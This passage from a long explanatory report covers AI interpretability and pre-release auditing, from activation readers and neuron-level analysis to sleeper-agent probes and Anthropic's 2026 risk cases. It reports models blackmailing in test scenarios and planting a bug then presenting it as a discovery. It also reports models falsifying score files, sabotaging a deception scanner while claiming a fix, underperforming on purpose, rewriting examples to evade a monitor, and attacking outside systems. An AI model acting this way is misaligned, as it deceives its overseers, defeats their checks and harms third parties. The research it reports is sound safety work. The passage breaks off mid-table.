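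These words affect the model's answers. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" becomes active partway through its computation, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a few dozen concepts are active at one time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers compare this to a theory of human consciousness in which a small "global workspace" shares information among many separate processes, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

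Gurnee and colleagues used this tool to test directly whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its conduct. In a blackmail scenario like Kyle's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fake" and "fictional" active before it wrote anything. It did not blackmail the executive in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, about 7%.

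A rough calculation suggests that unstated suspicion mattered too. In the original runs, the model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180. If it had believed the scenario in all 52 and blackmailed at the later rate of 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail would have been about 2%. Either the model suspected a test without saying so, or removing the words changed something besides its suspicion. The second is possible because a model that can no longer represent the idea of a fake isn't quite the same as a model facing a real executive.

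In most of the altered runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused, usually arguing that blackmail is wrong. Its good conduct therefore did not depend entirely on its suspicion. The original test could not have shown this.

The lens also picked up signs of misconduct in the Opus 4.6 audit. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to find and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word connected with deception. In another transcript, the model edited a score file to make a system look better, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false figures. Auditors could see both actions in the transcripts, but the words the lens showed are evidence that the model wasn't merely confused.

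In the model from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 top-ranked words even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word. This result and the NLA's 12% to 15%, which looks far worse, measure different things. Gurnee and colleagues knew the hidden aim and counted two words chosen in advance. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out from a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

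A more basic limit is that a value may not appear in the workspace at all. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, the model said a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in perfect Spanish. A skill that training has made automatic doesn't need the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised bad habit might not need it either. A model that has learned to flatter over many thousands of training examples could do so with no word like "flattery" active anywhere, and such a stable tendency is closer to a value than a plan worked out on the spot is.

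Developers can also change what appears in a model's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On long coding tasks where an agent had faked a bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became more active in the workspace, and removing them undid most of the gain, so they were affecting conduct. This kind of training is closer to formation than to screening. But once a developer has trained a model to be ready to talk about honesty, finding "honest" in its workspace is weaker evidence that the training worked, and the developer has to look at what the model does.

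### Activation oracles and their blind spots

Activation oracles answer an auditor's questions about another model's activations. Like the NLA's verbaliser, they are trained models, and their training can teach them what to leave out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a small open model to keep a word secret, such as "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. An oracle trained on the moon-keeping model became worse at finding "moon", although the training might be expected to help. The table gives results for the models that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give hints.

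| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model keeping a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model keeping the same word | 35% | 51% |

Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read. This is a reason for developers to build the reader from an earlier or unrelated model as well as from the one under audit. An NLA begins as a copy of the audited model, so the same risk is worth testing there, although the NLA made from the auditing-game model did sometimes reveal that model's aim.

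Oracles also give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on a similar secret-word task, and they were right in 17% to 65% of cases. The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful sign of whether they were right. One oracle claimed 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong word for the same secret. Asking the question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Having the oracle score each word on a list of possible answers worked even better, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such list.

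Filtering by agreement makes an oracle's answers more accurate but discards most of them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. An auditor could trust the remaining answers, but they covered only 19.4% of the cases and about four in ten of the secrets the oracle had originally got right.

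Bauer and colleagues also describe how any of these tools can look better than it is. An oracle may use an activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text, in which case the auditor learns nothing that isn't in the transcript. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the reconstruction explicit. One model rebuilds the text and a separate one answers questions about it, so a person can inspect the rebuilt text. The method recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best competing method. But recovering text the auditor already has does little to reveal thoughts the model never wrote down.

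### Four questions about reading activations

Auditors with these tools have statements about a candidate's thoughts that the candidate didn't choose to make, which is evidence no abbot or security officer has ever had. In the Jesuits' account of conscience, the member decides what to disclose, whereas here the tool determines what is reported and may omit things or make them up. Auditors outside Anthropic can run NLAs on open models, but for Claude they depend on what the company publishes.

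A model could pass an audit it should fail because a bad habit operates without entering the workspace, because the activation reader has a blind spot, or because auditors sampled the wrong tokens or layer. All of these can happen even if the model doesn't know its activations are being read. The tools do make it less likely that a model passes because it spotted the test and behaved well, since auditors can now discount such runs or repeat them with the model's suspicion removed.

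What the researchers could check their findings against varied by case. They had actual records of the faulty translations that explained the language switching, and they knew the auditing-game model's aim. For unstated suspicion, they had only the three manipulations, which can show that a measure moves in the right direction but not how often it is wrong.

A description of an activation covers one moment in one task, so it is limited evidence of how a model would behave with more power. The best evidence of how these models would act in real situations came from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues used inspection to alter the model and then counted what it did. They tested one model in one kind of scenario. A more capable successor would need a new experiment, because it would have its own workspace and its own way of recognising tests.

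## The dispute over whether a whole network can be read

The auditors of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview read samples of a model's activity, taken from one layer at chosen words in chosen conversations. Some researchers want to work out what every part of a network does. With that knowledge, a developer could search a new model for a bad value instead of hoping that some test would bring it out. This work is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its aim as understanding the mechanisms that give networks their abilities.

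### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a network by the obvious method of labeling each neuron according to the inputs that activate it most. In 2020, researchers who tried this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, and language models turned out to have many of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

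The leading explanation was superposition. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each had its own neuron, and it needs to represent far more. So it represents concepts as combinations of neurons, which causes some confusion between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: owls, bribes and tornadoes. It can give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A researcher can score each concept by multiplying the activations by the matching numbers in its direction and adding the results. When the text is about owls, the activations are (1, 0), so owls score 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5. She gets the right answer if she ignores negative scores. When the text is about both owls and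 bribes, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two scores only 0.5. The scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But all three concepts affect the first neuron, so no single label fits it.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of a model's activations. It learns a long list of directions d and rewrites each activation h as a sum of them, each with a strength f that can't be negative. Leaving out some technical details, training minimises

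‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavily. In the toy example, a successful autoencoder would learn three directions for two neurons and represent (1, 0) as "owls, strength 1". Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

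Anthropic first extracted features from a tiny model with a layer of 512 neurons, where one feature seemed to represent God. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of them concerned deception and other dangerous subjects. Anthropic warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and called the work very preliminary.

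The features became less convincing under closer study. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature like the one for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on common measures as those trained on real models. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

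### From a hoped-for scan to narrower aims

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei described the most a developer could hope for, a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. He compared it to an MRI scan. A doctor can scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again to see whether the disease has receded, and a developer could examine a model in the same way before and after further training. Amodei said he would bet strongly on the field reaching this goal within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive sooner. Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

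Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* a few weeks later. He didn't dispute that the tools could find evidence of deception, but he argued that a developer also needs to know when there is none, and a tool that explains part of a network can't rule out deception in the rest. He didn't think testing conduct was reliable either, so he wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. An extra layer helps only if it catches faulty models that the others miss. Two checks that each miss 30% of faulty models will together miss 9% if their failures are unrelated, but still 30% if they miss the same models.

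By the end of 2025 his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that it now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests that today's models allow and that stand in for the real goal. Finding the hidden aim in a planted model is one example. The team gives several reasons for the change:

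- Sparse autoencoders never rebuilt activations exactly, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away.
- Models now work through long chains of reasoning and many uses of tools, which makes the computation much harder to follow.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the disabled part did.

The team had also spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures that didn't show whether the autoencoders were useful. It had expected detectors built on features to handle unfamiliar data better, but mostly they didn't. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

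His favourite case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for misalignment, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, its score rose to about 8%. They found the direction using one pair of contrasting prompts, while understanding very little about how the model worked overall.

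*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the change, arguing that researchers who must beat black-box methods on every task will keep whatever performs best and drop work that would have led to understanding. Others had already doubted that full understanding was possible. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks.

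### "Already clean"

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. He had helped create the view he criticized, as a co-author of the 2020 work on InceptionV1 and later as founder of OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reexamined the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it responds to a single thing, V shapes, which appear in cat faces and in the fronts of some cars seen at the right angle. It also fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He argues that most of the mess in InceptionV1 came from poor tools and flaws in the network's design. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training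 data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%.

He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones as it learns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another mostly responded to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

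His best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, and the sign of the product determines whether the neuron pushes the computation in one direction or the exact opposite. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

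The audit relied on AI tools to examine neurons and on a judgement of what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), appeared on 10 November and contains more careful measurements. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested whether someone who has only the description can pick out the texts that activate the neuron, estimate how strongly it will respond, and write new texts that activate it. They also ran the analysis on random directions to check whether the method would find tidy meanings in anything.

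Others had been moving back to neurons too. In an earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues studied circuits, the sets of components that work together on a task. They found that neurons described circuits about as compactly as sparse autoencoders did, without the need to train a second network. In a test of whether a model matches verbs to their subjects, about a hundred neurons were enough to control its choice. Cammarata's claim is broader, because Arora and colleagues traced circuits for particular tasks and didn't try to label a whole network.

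In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John, so a reader of that description would see two unrelated subjects. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

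### How much the 90% figure means

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked like they had more than one meaning.

The figures in circulation count different things, which makes it hard to tell how much has changed.

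| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI | Neurons in GPT-2 XL whose automatic description predicted their activity well | 1.7% |
| Hindustan Times | Neurons in GPT-2 XL with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | 1% or less |

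*NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activity into separate meanings and groups similar ones. It found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This need not contradict Cammarata, because these groups could all belong to one job. But whether a neuron counts as having one job depends on how broadly someone groups its meanings.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy makes or grows all of them. But a determined reader can find something in common among almost any five items, so grouping this generously risks producing labels made up to fit the known examples. The companion paper's prediction tests are better evidence than the 90% figure because such labels should fail on new examples.

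Nanda's other objection is that knowing what every neuron does would not reveal what each combination of neurons does, and there are vastly more combinations than neurons. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. The 2% to 4% that remain unexplained amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, and nobody knows whether they are harmless.

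Size may make the task harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a researcher who writes as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep, for each word fragment, so that its predictions get no more than slightly worse. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as more of a network is explained, because each explanation limits what neighbouring parts can mean. The two claims can both be true. The study appeared on a forum without much scrutiny, and it measures only how many neurons matter, not how hard they are to read.

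Neurons are also only part of a language model. Another part, attention, moves information between words. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need a different method to study attention and thinks no single tool will be enough, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It concentrates on catching bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

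Lindsey's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. He puts more weight on new demand than on past disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that continues, reading what a model writes will catch fewer problems. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

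An investigator in that position knows which conversation went wrong and can study its activations, but an examiner deciding whether to trust a new model has no such conversation yet.

### Tendencies that no input calls up

Researchers usually read activations, which a model has only when it is processing something, so they can miss behaviour that their test inputs don't trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the habit. Training the models against prompts that brought out similar misbehaviour made them better at recognising the real trigger, so the habit became harder to find.

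Three months later Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a hopeful result, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They gave a model a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the model's activations in the two cases gave the direction for a linear probe. On the accuracy index that the polygraph researchers used, this probe scored above 0.99 at predicting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers could build it without knowing the trigger or the misbehaviour.

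But the probe responded only when the trigger was in the prompt, so an auditor who never mentioned 2024 would see nothing unusual in the activations and would pass the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that their training method might have made the signal unusually strong.

The rarer a trigger is, the less likely an auditor is to find it by chance. If it occurs in one input in a million, an audit of 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million inputs. If the trigger is a secret phrase of ten words, a random search has almost no chance of finding it.

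Developers can leave a probe running after release to check real inputs as they arrive, so nobody has to guess the trigger. An abbot has no comparable tool. But when deception is rare, most of the answers a probe flags may be honest, the same problem that made the polygraph so poor at finding spies. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Among a million answers, ten of them deceptive, it would catch nearly all ten and flag about 10,000 honest ones. The researchers judged such probes promising but not yet a robust defence. Luke Bailey and colleagues had already found that attackers can craft inputs that produce harmful answers without the model's activations alerting a probe.

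The other way around the difficulty is to read the weights, which don't depend on any input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. Their test models included some with hidden triggers and some that had picked up traits from harmless-looking data, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is among the most useful results in the neuron revival for developers, who keep the earlier version of every model. But the researchers planted these faults too, so the traces may be clearer than those of a natural fault.

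Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to remove dangerous hacking knowledge from a model. Most appeared to hide it instead. Someone testing only the model's conduct would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Having all of a network's weights doesn't guarantee, even in principle, that someone can find everything in them. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network and under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will detect, even with all the weights and the training data. Their proof involves a malicious expert, and nobody has reason to think that ordinary training produces anything like it.

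### Whether a value has a location

Suppose these practical problems were solved and a developer had an accurate account of every neuron. Would that account include a value such as honesty? Philosophers have argued about the equivalent question for human minds since long before language models existed.

Jerry Fodor argued that to believe or want something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays a particular part in the mind's processing. Philosophers sometimes picture this as a sentence stored in a "belief box" or a "desire box". If models work like this, an inspector with a full map of a network could read its beliefs and desires. Some findings point that way. A single direction in a model's activations controls much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and removing that direction makes it comply. The preference for owls that passed between models also behaved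 much like a single direction.

The rival view goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Eric Schwitzgebel, its best-known defender today, holds that to have an attitude is to fit a certain pattern of dispositions to act, react and think. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to her students are biased. On his account, she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it, and once we know all her tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes. A model that is candid in conversation but fakes results on long coding tasks might likewise be somewhere between valuing honesty and not valuing it, in which case there would be no further fact about its true value to find.

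Daniel Dennett's example fits AI better still. The designer of a chess program says that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and useful for predicting the program's moves, yet no such rule is written in the program. The habit results from many other rules working together.

Fodor replied that thoughts must be represented, but that the rules by which a mind moves from one thought to another may be built in. This reply protects his theory but doesn't help an inspector much. A value that is a stable tendency sounds more like a built-in rule than a thought, so even on Fodor's view it could be missing from a list of everything the model represents.

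Inspection could still be useful if Dennett is right. An engineer who understood the chess program thoroughly could work out that the queen would come out early by following the rules through many positions, even if no line of code specified it. Reading values from a network would then resemble calculating its conduct in situations nobody has tested. That is much harder than looking something up, and the engineer would still have to decide which situations to calculate.

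Cammarata's view is closer to Dennett's than the slogan "already clean" suggests. Hyperdimensional quotes him as now seeing neurons less as nouns and more "as control flow", meaning that a neuron matters for what it lets through and what it keeps out. He also expects "deception" to divide into finer components once someone maps the parts of a model that contribute to it. If he is right, an inspector shouldn't expect to find a single neuron for dishonesty.

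### What an examiner could do with a full reading

The evidence would be more complete than any examiner has ever had, but AI agents, rather than people, would have to read it and label millions of neurons. A developer would probably use its best existing model for this. If that model had a fault and passed it on to its successor, it would be labeling the neurons of a model with the same fault. Having an unrelated model label a sample of the same neurons would be a precaution that takes little extra work.

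A bad model could pass because the fault lies in a combination of neurons whose labels are each harmless, in the few per cent that nobody has explained, or in something a neuron does very rarely. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare extra use for tornadoes. That extra use is harmless, but "one main job" would describe a neuron with a harmful rare use equally well.

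Researchers can check an individual label as often as they like by predicting how a neuron will respond and comparing the prediction with its actual response. They have no similar way to check that a model contains no dangerous tendency, which is the conclusion a developer most wants. The nearest substitute is to test methods on planted backdoors, which has the same limits as using planted objectives in the blind audits.

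A successor model with new tools and permissions will meet inputs that its examiners never ran, and reading its weights would be most useful for predicting its conduct in those cases. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning mostly reuses what neurons already did, so a map of a model's neurons might still be accurate after further training. A model trained from scratch has new neurons and would need a new map.

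## The evidence behind decisions to release new models in 2026

Developers releasing new models in 2026 could not read a whole network, so they had to judge from other evidence whether each model was safe enough. Anthropic has published its reasoning at length. In its February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company claimed that models trained in its usual way were unlikely to have dangerous aims that they pursued across many situations. It also claimed that simulated scenarios, interpretability work and monitored use had found no such aims in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

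Anthropic thought that no single claim was enough, but that together the claims made a hidden aim very unlikely. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, mainly doubted how much the assessment could detect. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more that went undetected.

### The case for Mythos Preview

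Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, was a much bigger step up in ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It called the model the best aligned Anthropic had released and also probably the riskiest. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs.

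Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt serious harm, and whether an attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security. The table shows Anthropic's evidence on the first question, which concerns the model's values.

| Evidence | What Anthropic found | Weight it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | No sign of hidden, consistent aims in past Claude models | Some, but less than before, because the jump in ability was larger |
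| Monitoring of training | Some cheating on tasks, no sign of unexpected aims | Moderately strong |
| Behavioural audits | The best conduct of any Claude model so far, with rare reckless actions | More for faults that show everywhere, less for faults that need particular circumstances |
| Monitored use by its own staff | Rare reckless actions, which early versions sometimes seemed to cover up | The main protection against a model that behaves well only in tests |
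| Limits on secret-keeping | Better than earlier models at working unnoticed, but still seldom successful | Moderate |
| Interpretability | Suppressing the model's sense of being tested changed little about deception or power-seeking | Some, alongside monitored use |

If an audit finds no hidden aim, the model may have none, may have concealed one, or may have one that the audit didn't bring out. Anthropic largely dismissed the second possibility for Mythos Preview because it thought the model couldn't keep a secret well enough. In one set of tests, models had to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched. Earlier models that reasoned at length almost never completed it unnoticed, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Mythos Preview also gave away a password during long conversations with an automated investigator.

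These results are evidence about whether a model can deceive, but they are little evidence about whether it wants to. Similarly, an abbot might trust a novice who blushes whenever he lies, but he can't use blushing to judge a novice who has learned to control his face. The tests may also underestimate the model's ability to deceive. The secret was in the prompt, and a model may find that harder to conceal than an aim it acquired in training. A model that wanted to look harmless could also fail on purpose. Anthropic thought deliberate failure unlikely, though in another test it found one transcript where Mythos Preview deliberately chose a worse submission to look less suspicious.

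Anthropic tested its training monitor on known examples of cheating, and the monitor caught about 90% of them. The company then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor caught reliably. After one rewrite, all of them still triggered a serious alarm. After up to ten rounds in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

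Inspecting models' internals was a small part of Anthropic's case. The company said it was further reassured by a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models. When it suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness and repeated its tests, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions. But the company had no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real.

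Anthropic then listed six ways the model could cause lasting damage and rated each reason for thinking it wouldn't. Of the 21 ratings, eleven were "moderate" and ten were "weak". One of the six risks was that the model might poison its successors' training data. Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of a motive as a moderate reason for confidence and its own review of the data as a weak one. It left out the case in which successors pick up habits just by training on the model's ordinary output. Anthropic knows this often happens, and expects to handle an inherited habit much as it would handle the original one. Values are more likely to be passed on this way than by deliberate poisoning, since it requires no intention on the model's part.

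Anthropic relied partly on a calculation about repeat attacks to judge whether an attack would succeed. Its monitors mostly read transcripts afterwards and may miss one attack, but it expected that a model that attacked once would attack again. Suppose the model attacks independently with probability p at each of n good opportunities. Its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37% when n is large. The other 63% overstates the chance of a repeat attack, because in more than half of those cases the model never attacks. If such a model attacks at all, the chance that it does so only once is about 58%. The argument works better against a model that attacks more often, and Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could control its attack rate so precisely.

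### From "very low" to "low"

In June, Anthropic reported in the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 that the model behaved slightly less well than Mythos Preview. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and interpretability evidence indicated that it was aware at the time that these were transgressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low. It reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. Any mistake in the earlier judgement would carry over to this one. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had attacked real computer systems.

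Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July, and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the argument claim by claim. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims fail if that one is false. The individual claims would have supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

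Anthropic distinguishes faults that appear across many situations, which it thinks it would notice, from faults that appear only in a particular context. One of thezvi's objections is that a fault might appear only when the model is confident nobody is testing it, or when it stands to gain a lot. Such a fault would be narrow by Anthropic's definition but as dangerous as a general one.

### Auditing known saboteurs

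In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether an audit before release would detect a new model working against its developer (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code, told it to sabotage the company's work, and collected its responses. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained copies on what was left. One copy also learned from invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. This produced three saboteurs, which they mixed with two harmless models.

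An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge five models, and he judged them all correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that one time in 32. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that scanned AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of deceptive phrases and reported that the program was fixed.

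On its own, the automated tester identified only the most blatant of the three. It had individually flagged nearly all the incriminating transcripts, but they were not apparent from its summary and averages because all five models committed far more minor misbehavior than a released model does. Treutlein and colleagues add that these saboteurs were easier to catch because they made no effort to hide and sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The audit therefore shows that Anthropic can find a careless saboteur if a person reads the worst transcripts.

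In a later, harder test reported in April, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after the model had used the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour because it never created those conditions, even though the model had not been trained to conceal anything. Anthropic's monitoring of real use did detect the behaviour, and its monitoring of training detected the data that had caused it.

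### Models that went beyond their authority

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before its staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent. The tests missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which emerged later in monitored internal use, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access.

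The summer's incidents were more serious. On four occasions, Claude models in cybersecurity exercises attacked systems belonging to outsiders. Each model was told to find a secret on a fictional target's computer and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It found three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

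An incident at another company prompted the search, thezvi points out. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic has examined three of its four incidents in depth.

| Model | What it did | What investigation showed afterwards |
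|---|---|---|
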